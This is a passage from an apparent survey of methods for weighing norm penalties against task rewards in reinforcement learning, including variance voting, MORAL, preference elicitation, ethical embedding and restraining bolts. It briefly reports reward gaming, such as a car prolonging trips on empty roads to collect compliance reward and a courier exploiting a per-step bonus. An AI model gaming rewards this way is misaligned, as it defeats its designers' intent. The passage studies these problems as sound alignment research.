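The robot now treats the serious violation differently from the minor one, and multiplying both penalties by 10 wouldn't change its choices. But it therefore responds only to relative severity. If the milder act were injuring a cyclist and the worse one were seven times as bad, the numbers would be the same, and the robot would injure the cyclist to save time. Whenever all the shortcuts gain the same amount and the credences are equal, the robot commits every violation whose penalty is below the norm's typical size (its root mean square), however bad the violation is.

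The scaled penalties also depend on the mix of situations. If only 1% of deliveries offered the playground shortcut, the penalty for crossing the lawn would be 3.3 instead of 0.8, even though the lawn was the same. The agent's decisions can affect this mix because they determine which states it visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which each of two choices changes the variances enough to make the other choice win, so the algorithm switches back and forth forever. In their trolley experiments, however, the variances converged.

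### An option nobody takes

Another problem is that the variance counts every available action, including ones that are never best under either theory. Ecoffet and Lehman added such an action, "doomsday", to the simplest trolley problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. It raised the variance of utilitarianism far more than that of deontology, which weakened the utilitarian vote on every other action. The agent then did nothing in many cases where it had diverted the trolley before. If we again treat each episode as one decision and average the variances over all values of X, the doomsday action raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people from about 37% to about 78%. Adding the doomsday action had no effect on Nash voting.

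The same thing can happen to the courier if it gains a third option.

| Third option | Its task reward | Its penalty | Cost of crossing the garden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 4 |
| Driving through a crowd | 10 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Abandoning a valuable parcel | −100 | 0 | 112 |

(The last column assumes equal credence and a single situation.) The robot never drives through the crowd, because the long route earns the same reward without a penalty. But including that option makes the penalty for crossing the garden a hundred times smaller relative to the task reward, as if most of the norm's vote had gone toward keeping the robot out of the crowd. Listing more of the awful things a robot could do would therefore make it less careful about ordinary violations. Adding an option that is terrible for the task has the opposite effect and makes the relative penalty for trespassing larger.

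One could delete any option that every voter considers worse than some alternative. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that adding a third theory that favors doomsday, even one with a small credence, would bring the doomsday option back. In the courier's case, driving through the crowd would stay on the list if it were slightly faster than crossing the garden.

A complete repair may be impossible. Ecoffet and Lehman point to Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting. It implies that if a deterministic voting system never picks an option that all voters rank below another, and adding an option never makes a different existing option win, the system must be a dictatorship. Variance voting meets the first condition and so fails the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting meets the second condition but fails the first. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a researcher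 who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, extends the conclusion to normalisation rules and adds that none of them is immune to lying. It describes the group's search for a principled rule as in a certain sense a failure.

### The defenders' replies

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would calculate the variance once, over all the decisions a person might face, so a terrible option in one day's decision can't change the scale. They give two reasons for this "broad" version. It lets a theory treat some decisions as more important than others, and it avoids cycles, in which a rule recommends A over B, B over C and C over A. They prove that every rule that rescales within each decision can produce such a cycle.

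The broad version needs a weight for every possible option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", roughly how likely each option seemed before any evidence. In the courier example, giving the crowd a low weight reduces the distortion, but less than one might expect, because variance depends on the square of the penalty. If the crowd has a weight of 1% and the two ordinary routes share the rest, the penalty for crossing the garden is 0.2. If the crowd's weight is one in 10,000, the penalty is 1.8, less than half the original 4.

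In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) prefer to rescale within each decision, although two of them also wrote the article that defends the broad version. They are "not confident" in this preference, but one reason they give is that people can at least estimate the values of the options in front of them. They accept that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks first. They think incomparable theories have no true exchange rate, so a rate that varies between decisions isn't mistaken. A related objection is that a designer could change the result by describing one option as two. They answer it by weighting the options, so that the two halves share the original weight and the variance stays the same.

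According to Gustafsson, this doesn't help when a new option appears that is just as good as an old one on every theory. The two together have more weight than the old one had, so the variance changes, although the agent has gained nothing worth choosing. He also objects that what someone should do now shouldn't depend on what they believed before they had any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be no principled way to choose the weights.

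A robot with a narrow job is an easier case than a person facing every possible decision. The courier's makers could record a year of deliveries, list the options at each junction and calculate both variances from the list. Someone would still have to decide whether to include driving onto a crowded pavement, and the table above shows that this decision could change the penalty for trespassing a hundredfold.

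### Whether a task reward deserves a vote

The case for equal votes assumes that the voters are rival views about what one ought to do, that one of them may be true, and that nobody can compare their units. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend equal votes only for theories that cannot be compared. They agree with critics that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, so when a comparison is possible, a theory for which little is at stake should get little influence.

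A task reward meets none of these conditions. Nobody thinks there is a 50% chance that delivering parcels quickly is all that matters, so there is no degree of belief to use as its credence. The designer has to pick a number, which is in effect a weight. Setting it to one half would give a dress code and a rule against injuring people the same total influence over the courier. That kind of neutrality makes sense between moral theories when we don't know which is right, but much less sense when people already agree that one rule is far more important than the other.

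Credences also limit how many votes a theory can have. If a philosopher discovers that deontology comes in two versions, they divide its credence between the two, so deontology's total stays the same. If each objective instead gets one vote, a company could outvote the norm by listing speed, battery life and customer satisfaction as separate objectives.

The argument for a vote is stronger if we treat the voters as the people affected, such as the customer waiting for the parcel and the owner of the garden. People can be treated unfairly, and comparing their interests is the original economic problem. But the rewards would then have to measure how much the delivery and the trespass matter to those people. Points for a fast delivery may measure only what it is worth to the company, and a penalty inferred from the behavior of people out for a stroll doesn't measure the harm to the owner.

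Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that their method could balance goods that can't be compared, such as economic development and the environment. Ecoffet and Lehman also argue, on practical grounds, that designers may sometimes find it easier to set each reward's share of influence than to guess at weights whose effects interact. Variance voting with a credence other than one half could therefore be a useful starting point for the courier. The courier's makers would still need another reason to believe that the resulting exchange rate is right, since a garden owner and a customer can both understand the question of how late a parcel may be to spare a flower bed.

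## Asking people how much task reward a violation is worth

Statistical rules and equal votes both produce an exchange rate without asking anyone what a violation is worth. Researchers call asking people "preference elicitation". The case for it is that an exchange rate is a human judgement about a trade-off, so only choices that involve the trade-off can reveal it. To learn whether sparing a flower bed justifies a late parcel, the courier's makers need to see choices in which doing the job well conflicts with keeping the norm, and idle strollers don't face such choices.

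### Bracketing the price of a trespass

Suppose the makers ask a resident whether the robot should cut through a garden when this adds 4 to the task reward, and she says no. They then ask about an urgent delivery on which the shortcut adds 15, and she says yes. If she is consistent, her exchange rate for a trespass lies between 4 and 15. The robot should therefore stay out of the garden on the ordinary delivery, but the range is too wide to decide the rush order, where the shortcut adds 10, so the makers should ask about that next. Each question near the middle of the range roughly halves it.

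The arbitrary size of the learned penalty doesn't affect how the robot behaves. The resident's answers put the weight between 4 and 15 if the penalty is 1, and between 0.4 and 1.5 if it is 10. The weight times the penalty is between 4 and 15 in both cases, because the answers constrain how much task reward a violation is worth.

The resident can't judge a gain of 4 points of task reward, so the robot's makers have to convert points into units she understands. If a point stands for five minutes saved, they should ask her about delays of 20 and 75 minutes. The conversion has to be right, because her answer is about minutes and the robot will apply it to points.

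She may also refuse to give a single figure for all trespasses. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, gave people a story in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money, for example $1 million, to paint his neighbour's house blue. They argue that people sometimes judge whether breaking a rule is acceptable by imagining what everyone affected would agree to, and report that neither fixed rules nor a count of costs and benefits explains the answers. If so, the amount of task reward that justifies a trespass may depend on whether the garden's owner would benefit from it. A weighted sum with the same penalty for every trespass cannot represent that. The makers could ask about each kind of case separately, but the number of questions would grow quickly.

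Strict bracketing also can't recover from a wrong answer. If the resident's true rate is 8 and she carelessly says no to a gain of 10, the range becomes 10 to 15. Later questions only narrow that range, so the estimate can never reach 8. A better method treats each answer as evidence that could be wrong.

### How MORAL turns answers into weights

MORAL, the method of Peschl and colleagues, does this in two stages. In the first, it learns a reward function from each set of demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A network called the discriminator is trained to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, while the agent is trained to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. The discriminator contains a function that scores each step, and this function becomes the learned reward. MORAL also uses the trained agent, which imitates the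 demonstrator, later.

The second stage combines the learned rewards with the hand-written task reward, using weights inferred from comparisons of whole runs. The Bradley-Terry model is used again, but a run's reward is now the weighted sum of its totals on each reward function.

MORAL starts with a uniform distribution over all lists of non-negative weights whose squares sum to at most 1. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every list by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. A careless answer makes the true weights less probable but doesn't rule them out. Between questions, the agent trains on the weighted sum, using the average weights under the current distribution.

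To choose a question, MORAL samples pairs of runs from the agent's recent behaviour. For each pair it estimates how much of the distribution each of the two possible answers would remove, and takes the smaller figure. The pair with the highest such figure becomes the next question, so the answer should be informative whichever way it goes. (Taken literally, the formula gives its top score to two identical runs as well, which teach nothing. Peschl and colleagues' code uses an approximate likelihood that would give such a pair a score of zero.)

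The pairs come from the agent's own runs, so a courier that has stopped trespassing will produce no more questions about trespassing, even if its current exchange rate is far too high. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck this way. They reward the agent for some randomness in its actions, and suggest a separate exploration policy for environments where the relevant events are rare.

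### The emergency and delivery gridworlds

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simulated worlds. Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answered all the questions, so the results are evidence about the algorithm but not about people.

In the emergency world, an agent and six lost people start at random places on a 6 × 6 grid. Over 75 steps, the agent earns 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher in the corner, and the people don't affect the task reward. MORAL learned the norm of helping them from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to save as many as possible. It then queried a simulated expert 25 times over 6 million training steps. The expert preferred whichever run saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

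After 10 questions the agent consistently saved everyone, though it spent less time on the fire than it could have. After 25 it saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns a single reward from comparisons, without the demonstrations or the task reward, saved 5.62 people after 1,000 questions but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher.

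The extinguisher can earn at most 7.5 per episode, so every exchange rate above 7.5 per person ranks the runs exactly as the expert did. MORAL only had to find a rate above 7.5, which is easier than locating a resident's rate somewhere between 4 and 15.

The delivery world is a 16 × 16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has 50 steps and earns 1 per delivery. The agent helps people in one set of demonstrations and cleans tiles in the other, and it avoids the vases in both. Peschl and colleagues gave the simulated expert a target mix, such as three deliveries for each person helped and each tile cleaned. They tried every combination of 1, 2 and 3. The expert preferred whichever run came closer to the mix. After 25 questions, most of the trained agents matched their targets closely.

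That expert had no exchange rate. It was indifferent between a run with one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned, and a run with five of each, whereas anyone who put a fixed positive value on each would choose the second. MORAL's model of the answers was therefore wrong, yet the method still found weights that produced the right mix. This is encouraging evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show how accurately MORAL would recover an exchange rate that someone did have.

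Another limit is that people's answers change only the weights on the learned rewards. No question mentioned the vases, so their protection depended on the weights of the two learned rewards, and agents with more weight on deliveries broke more of them. When Peschl and colleagues left out the delivery reward and had the expert favour runs that broke more vases, breakages still fell during training. Both learned rewards discourage breaking vases and neither weight can be negative, so the answers couldn't reverse the norm. Answers also can't set a separate penalty for each norm inside one learned reward. If the courier's makers learn a single function that penalises both trespassing and queue-jumping, the answer to a question about gardens will change the penalty for queue-jumping too.

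Peschl and colleagues also tested how much question choice and answer quality matter. With randomly chosen questions, agents ended further from their targets after 50 questions than after 25. Replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones sharply increased the error, and replacing more increased it by less. Even with 30% random answers, agents did slightly better with deliberately chosen questions than with random questions and perfect answers.

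### Dividing by the expert's return

Before asking any questions, MORAL divides each learned reward by the absolute value of the return that its imitating agent collects:

scaled reward = learned reward / |expert's return|.

This matters even though the answers will determine the weights, because MORAL limits the weights to 1 and assumes a fixed noise level, so the size of a reward affects how strongly it reacts to an answer. Suppose the learned penalty for trespassing is 1,000 and the resident compares the courier's two usual routes, where the shortcut gains 4. About 99.7% of the allowed pairs of weights then predict that she will prefer the long route. If she picks the shortcut by mistake, that one answer removes nearly the whole distribution. If the penalty is 0.001 instead, no allowed weights give her more than a 50.03% chance of preferring the long route, so MORAL would treat a person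 who always refuses the shortcut as if she chose almost at random.

The size of the scaled penalty also serves as the starting guess. The initial distribution is symmetric in the two weights, so the exchange rate is equally likely to be above or below the scaled penalty for one violation. This guess stops mattering after many answers, but it may still have some influence after ten.

Dividing by the expert's return removes the arbitrary unit, but it has the same weakness as dividing by the mean. Strollers who never trespass have a penalty of zero, so the formula divides by zero.

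MORAL's learned rewards have a similar problem, although they are not clean penalties. If the first stage works perfectly, the discriminator can no longer tell the agent from the expert, and its formula then implies that the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. For an expert whose only choice on each walk is whether to enter the garden, this gives the following figures.

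| How often the expert stays out | Learned gap between staying out and trespassing | Expert's average return | Gap after division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.2 | −0.325 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 4.6 | −0.056 | 82 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | −0.0079 | 873 |

The learned gap triples from the first row to the last, while the scaled gap grows about 130-fold. A very obedient expert therefore produces the same oversized penalty that the division was meant to prevent. Peschl and colleagues don't report this problem, but their demonstrators followed norms that required action, such as helping people, and not just avoidance.

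Potential shaping causes another problem, because it subtracts the starting state's potential from the expert's return (if the potential at the end is zero). An example is a penalty of 1 per trespass with an expert who trespasses on one walk in ten.

| Potential at the start | Expert's return | Penalty after division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| 9.9 | −10 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | undefined |

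All four rows express the same norm. At a weight of 1, the courier would keep out of the garden in the first row and cut through it in the second and third.

Shaping is a practical concern here because each of MORAL's reward networks adds a shaping term, a discounted difference of potentials, to a function of the current state. The architecture was designed so that the potentials would absorb any shaping and users could discard them, but Peschl and colleagues keep the whole sum as the reward. The shaping term can also distort the comparisons. The worlds are laid out at random, so the two runs in a question can start from different states, and the difference between their starting potentials then counts as a difference in how well the agent behaved.

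MORAL is partly protected because it learns the weights after the division. If the scaled penalty is ten times too small, enough answers will raise its weight relative to the task's by a factor of ten. A designer who borrowed the formula but set the weights by hand would not get this correction. It would be safer to divide by the difference between the expert's return and the return of a careless reference policy that starts in the same state. The starting potential then cancels, and a perfect expert no longer causes a division by zero. However, the designer would have to decide how careless the reference policy should be, and the more violations it commits, the smaller the scaled penalty becomes.

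### When learned rewards conflict

Some designers have two learned rewards that disagree and nobody available to answer questions yet. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. At least one method of inferring her wishes is confidently wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods, the standard Bayesian approach, makes every reward function improbable. They would rather have the agent become uncertain again, and they list four properties that its distribution over rewards should have:

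- It includes every reward function that takes each feature's value from one source or the other, in case the sources are wrong about different features.
- It includes all the trade-offs between those of the two sources.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the distribution lead to it too.
- It gives the behaviours favoured by the two sources about equal probability.

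The property about trade-offs matters most for asking questions. Suppose Alice's assistant can book flights that cost $1 and take 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. One source suggests that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, and the other suggests the reverse. The fastest flight is best under the first trade-off and the cheapest is best under the second, but each of the other two is best under some trade-off in between. An assistant that considers only the extremes has no reason to ask about those two flights.

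Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of rewards. It simulates one agent that pursues the first reward and another that pursues the second, and combines their runs in a random proportion, say 30 to 70. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds a single reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions builds up the distribution. They prove that pursuing any reward in it does at least as well, by the true reward, as pursuing the worse of the two originals. (The proof assumes the same noisy planning throughout.)

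MIRD has the agreement and balance properties but lacks the other two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose rewards take some features from each source. It gains the two missing properties but keeps only a weak form of the agreement property. A weighted sum of the two rewards has only part of the agreement property and none of the others.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested how well different methods balance two rewards in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or toast. One reward gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The agent was designed to keep its options open, so it should make dough and stop. When the two rewards were added together, it always made toast. The larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one least often with MIRD and its variant, although the agent sometimes did nothing.

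In another test, both reward functions gave a small reward for pasta, which needs the flour itself, but one gave a much larger reward for cake and the other for toast. MIRD made the flour into dough, because neither simulated agent ever cooked pasta. MIRD-IF saved the flour in case both reward functions were wrong about which food was best. Which behaviour is better depends on how much the designer trusts the reward functions, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat this as a trade-off.

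For the courier, the simulated agent that pursues the task reward always takes the shortcut, and the one that pursues the norm never does. MIRD would mix the two, and the mixture would be the same for a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 as long as both agents behaved almost perfectly. Its distribution therefore doesn't measure how bad a trespass is, but it does show that the right choice is unsettled, which gives the robot a reason to ask the resident. Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed the method partly for robots that can ask such questions, but they didn't test that use.

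### What happens when real people answer

Asking people for weights directly tends to work poorly. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55% of participants who saw only the reward functions picked good ones no more often than chance. Most did better with a score for how well each function agreed with stated preferences between runs. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned the rewards for a simulated lunar lander from the same brief, and their weights for crashing and for landing safely varied widely.

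Comparisons are easier to answer. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learned a set of basic reward functions for language-model answers, covering qualities such as formality and length, and inferred each user's weights on them. They asked 28 volunteers to pick the answer they preferred in each of 15 pairs. On 15 further questions, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In a separate test on existing data, 15 answers to questions chosen to be most informative worked as well as over 40 answers to random questions.

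Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights during training because the scale of the weights is ambiguous. This causes no problems unless someone later adds a separate task reward. Their volunteers chose between styles and did not have to decide how much task reward would justify a violation.

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the courier example. In the study, 24 participants described in ordinary language how a robot should move through pictured rooms. Language models turned the descriptions into rules, and the rules into weights between 0 and 1 for efficiency, speed, and distance from people and from objects. Participants rated the clarity of the rules at over 6 out of 7, but they never saw a robot act on the weights. In separate trials in a supermarket, asking the robot to keep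 its distance raised its average distance from a person from 0.94 to 1.23 metres and lengthened its path by 42%, from 2.31 to 3.28 metres. Approving of the rule "keep clear of people" does not imply agreeing to that increase in path length.

Other studies tell participants which trade-off to express. In *CRED* (2026), the instructions for a navigation task implied a penalty of 1 per unit of path length, 2 for crossing grass and 5 for asphalt, and the experimenters checked whether the algorithm recovered these numbers. The 21 crowd workers in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) balanced image realism against vividness to match an assigned goal. These designs suit testing an algorithm, because the right answer is known, but they can't measure how participants themselves would weigh crossing grass against a longer path.

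People differ in the priorities they express. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States make choices involving 11 ethical principles for AI systems. Participants generally gave privacy, fairness and transparency the highest priority, but priorities varied by country and between medical, financial and educational uses. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. An exchange rate averaged across people who differ this much would describe few of them.

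### Whether people give the same answer twice

Two studies of kidney allocation repeated the same moral questions over several days, asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 52 people answered at least 300 questions each in up to ten sessions. They gave their usual answer over 99% of the time on three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested ones. Only five people never changed an answer. Changed answers took longer than usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain them. Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied.

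That is a problem for bracketing, which narrows in on the point where the resident is nearly indifferent and so asks the questions she will answer least reliably. The harm is limited, though, if her underlying rate does not change. Suppose it is 9 and the makers settle on 8. The robot will then trespass wrongly only for gains between 8 and 9, and by her own valuation the net loss from each mistake is less than 1.

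Some people's priorities also change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. For 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the importance of each feature also shifted substantially between sessions. Models trained on these people's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often than models of the most stable participants. In three of four tests, the unstable group's models also made more errors as time since training increased.

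Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show whether such a person has thought harder or grown tired. The courier's makers need to know which, because they should follow a considered change of mind but not a lapse of attention. They could repeat some questions a week later and ask the resident to explain any changed answers.

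## Making the penalty large enough to enforce the norm

Asking the resident how long a delay would justify a trespass assumes that some delay would. She might reply that none would, and most people would say the same about many norms. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, give the example of a robot sent to buy something, which should never decide to steal it. If no task reward can justify breaking a norm, the designer doesn't need to work out how much reward would offset a violation. The penalty only has to be large enough that the best policy always complies, and any larger penalty leads to the same best policy.

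This gives the norm lexicographic priority, which means that no gain on the task makes up for any loss on the norm. Task reward only breaks ties between options that do equally well on the norm, just as later letters affect the order of words in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

This approach needs less from human data than the others do. A penalty of 1 and a penalty of 10 both mark trespassing as a violation, and the designer can raise either one until it is large enough. Whether the data rank the garden above or below the playground matters only if the robot has no lawful route and must cross one of them.

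### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on the norm, and ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward of any ethical policy. They use the term "ethical embedding" for finding a weight at which every best policy is ethical-optimal.

For the courier, any weight that puts the exchange rate above 4 is enough, so a penalty of 1 needs a weight above 4 and a penalty of 10 needs one above 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves more generally that changing the size of a fixed penalty doesn't change which policies are ethical, so the size can be arbitrary if the weight is computed afterwards.

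With more options, each policy that breaks the norm has its own threshold, which is the extra task return divided by the extra penalty. The weight has to exceed the largest of these thresholds. Suppose the courier can also try a lane whose gate is locked half the time, and cuts through the garden whenever it finds the gate locked. The penalty for a trespass is 1.

| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Best when the weight is |
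| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 14 | −1 | below 2 |
| Lane with the gate | 13 | −0.5 | between 2 and 6 |
| Long route | 10 | 0 | above 6 |

Ruling out the lane takes a larger weight than ruling out the shortcut, even though the lane breaks the norm half as often, because the lane earns more extra reward per violation (3 / 0.5 = 6, compared with 4 / 1 = 4). If the lane earned 11 instead of 13, no weight would make it the best policy, and the designer could ignore it when setting the weight.

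The policies that are best for at least one weight form the convex hull. Checking every policy is usually impossible, since an agent with five actions in each of 20 states has about 95 trillion policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead use convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return the agent can expect from there. It updates this number by adding each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the states that may follow, and keeping the largest result. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of pairs for each state, each consisting of a task return and a norm return. It updates the pairs in the same way, pools the results for all actions, and keeps only the pairs that are best for at least one weight. Once the sets stop changing, the algorithm selects the ethical-optimal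 policy and solves for the weight above which that policy beats all the others.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this in a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 on each step that doesn't reach it. It also loses 10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and gains 10 for putting it in a bin. The convex hull contains three policies.

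| Policy | Task return | Norm penalty | Reward for using the bin | Best when the weight is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Get past without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Discounting reduces the reward for using the bin from 10 to 2.4. They suggest a weight of 0.71, and an agent trained in the resulting environment learned to use the bin. A weight just above 0.24 would already have protected the other agent. The extra weight makes a praiseworthy act worth the detour.

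### The conditions of the guarantee

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one policy is ethical. Each unethical policy has a finite threshold, and only finitely many policies need to be considered, so any weight above the largest threshold is sufficient. They compare the requirement that an ethical policy exists to the principle that "ought implies can". In their setting, such a policy may not exist because it must have both the lowest penalties and the highest rewards for praiseworthy acts, and the two may conflict. With a single penalty function, some policy always has the lowest expected penalty, but that penalty may not be zero. For example, if every route crosses a garden, a courier following the "ethical" policy still trespasses.

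The guarantee also covers only agents that learn the best policy or, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates it, one close enough to the best. At the smallest sufficient weight, 0.71, the policy has to be very close, because taking the garbage to the bin is worth 2.294 in total and merely getting past the garbage is worth 2.27. An agent could therefore ignore the bin and still achieve about 99% of the best possible return.

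*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tests agents in a tiny Pac-Man maze with one ghost, which they must not eat. One agent trained on a weighted sum of norm penalties and task rewards. Another kept only the actions with the highest expected norm return at each step and chose among them by task return. Both learned the same policy, and after 9,000 training games they still ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without the norm. When a supervising program blocked forbidden moves, the same agents ate 0.001 ghosts per game and also won more often. Most of the violations were therefore avoidable, and neither agent had found the best policy.

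A weighted sum also controls only the average number of violations. Unless the best policy never violates the norm, the violations may be concentrated in a few bad episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents with various weights in the survival game Craftax. In the worst tenth of episodes, these agents averaged 2.2 violations. Agents trained to stay within one violation per episode earned about the same average return but averaged 1.04 violations in their worst tenth.

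### Restraining bolts

Other researchers have extended the idea to several norms at once, including norms about timing. Their method is named after the restraining bolt, which keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original version, from 2019, gives an agent extra reward when it satisfies a rule written in formal logic. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why this works badly for conditional norms. A car technically satisfies the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can collect reward by prolonging its trip on an empty road. The courier did much the same when it got a bonus for every step. Normative restraining bolts, introduced in 2024, therefore penalise violations and give no reward for compliance.

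For each norm, the designer writes a formula that describes what counts as a violation, such as leaving home and not reaching the market before sunset. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that tracks how close the agent is to a violation. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its surroundings, because at dusk it couldn't tell from its surroundings alone whether it had already been to the market. The agent receives the penalty when the automaton registers a violation.

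In the 2024 version, designers found the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) computes them from a ranking of the norms. Convex hull value iteration first lists the candidate policies. The method keeps those with the fewest expected violations of the top norm (with later violations discounted), then narrows these to the ones with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on, with the task last. A linear program, a standard way to minimise a sum under linear constraints, then finds the penalties with the smallest total for which the chosen policy beats the rest.

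One test of the method used a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, stay out of areas where bandits attack. The only way to the market leads through one such area. The algorithm set penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the dangerous area on the way to the market but avoided another one, where it would have found more resources.

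The more important norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already has a reason to go to the market, where it earns money. A penalty computed this way measures how much the agent could gain by violating the norm, which can be very different from how bad the violation is. If endangering a cyclist never gains the courier more than 0.5, an exchange rate of 0.6 is enough to prevent it, while preventing trespassing takes a rate above 4, even though endangering a cyclist is worse.

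Computing the merchant's two penalties took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies in the convex hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) report that an exact version of ethical embedding for several agents is usable only on small problems, and they propose an extension that uses deep reinforcement learning. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) rank several values, including safety and comfort, for a simulated self-driving car and show that the car's behaviour depends on how the values are ranked.

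### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replace the exact calculation with a search. Their Pac-Man maze has 55 dots, two capsules and two ghosts that wander at random. The scoring is the same as in the 2018 Pac-Man study, and the highest possible score is 1,795. They combine four norms into six sets:

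- Vegan: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- Vegetarian: the same, but it may eat the blue ghost.
- Hungry: it must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- HungryVegan and HungryVegetarian: Hungry together with Vegan or Vegetarian, with Hungry ranked higher.
- HungryPenaltyVegan: HungryVegan, plus a duty to skip a turn after eating a ghost.

For each set, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 points per violation. A search algorithm proposed new penalties based on the results so far. Each trial trained five agents and tested each of them on 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues then rated the trial by

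average score / highest possible score + Σ b^rank × share of possible violations avoided,

where more important norms have a higher rank and *b* is a number the designer chooses, here 10.

For Vegan, violations and scores fell as the penalty rose, then levelled off. The trial with the best rating had a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points for eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new agents for each set, using the chosen penalties, and tested each agent on 10,000 games. The table shows the results for the learning algorithm they had used in the search, either DQN or PPO (a common policy-gradient method).

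| Norm set | Violations per game without norms | Violations per game with norms | Average score with norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegan (DQN) | 3.71 | 0.009 | 869 |
| Vegetarian (DQN) | 1.85 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Hungry (PPO) | 0.73 | 0.056 | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan (PPO) | Hungry 0.73, Vegan 3.64 | Hungry 0.036, Vegan 1.03 | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian (DQN) | Hungry 0.65, Vegetarian 1.85 | Hungry 0.17, Vegetarian 0.21 | 1,223 |
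| HungryPenaltyVegan (PPO) | Hungry 0.73, Vegan 3.64, skipped turn 3.39 | Hungry 0.033, Vegan 1.10, skipped turn 0.003 | 1,030 |

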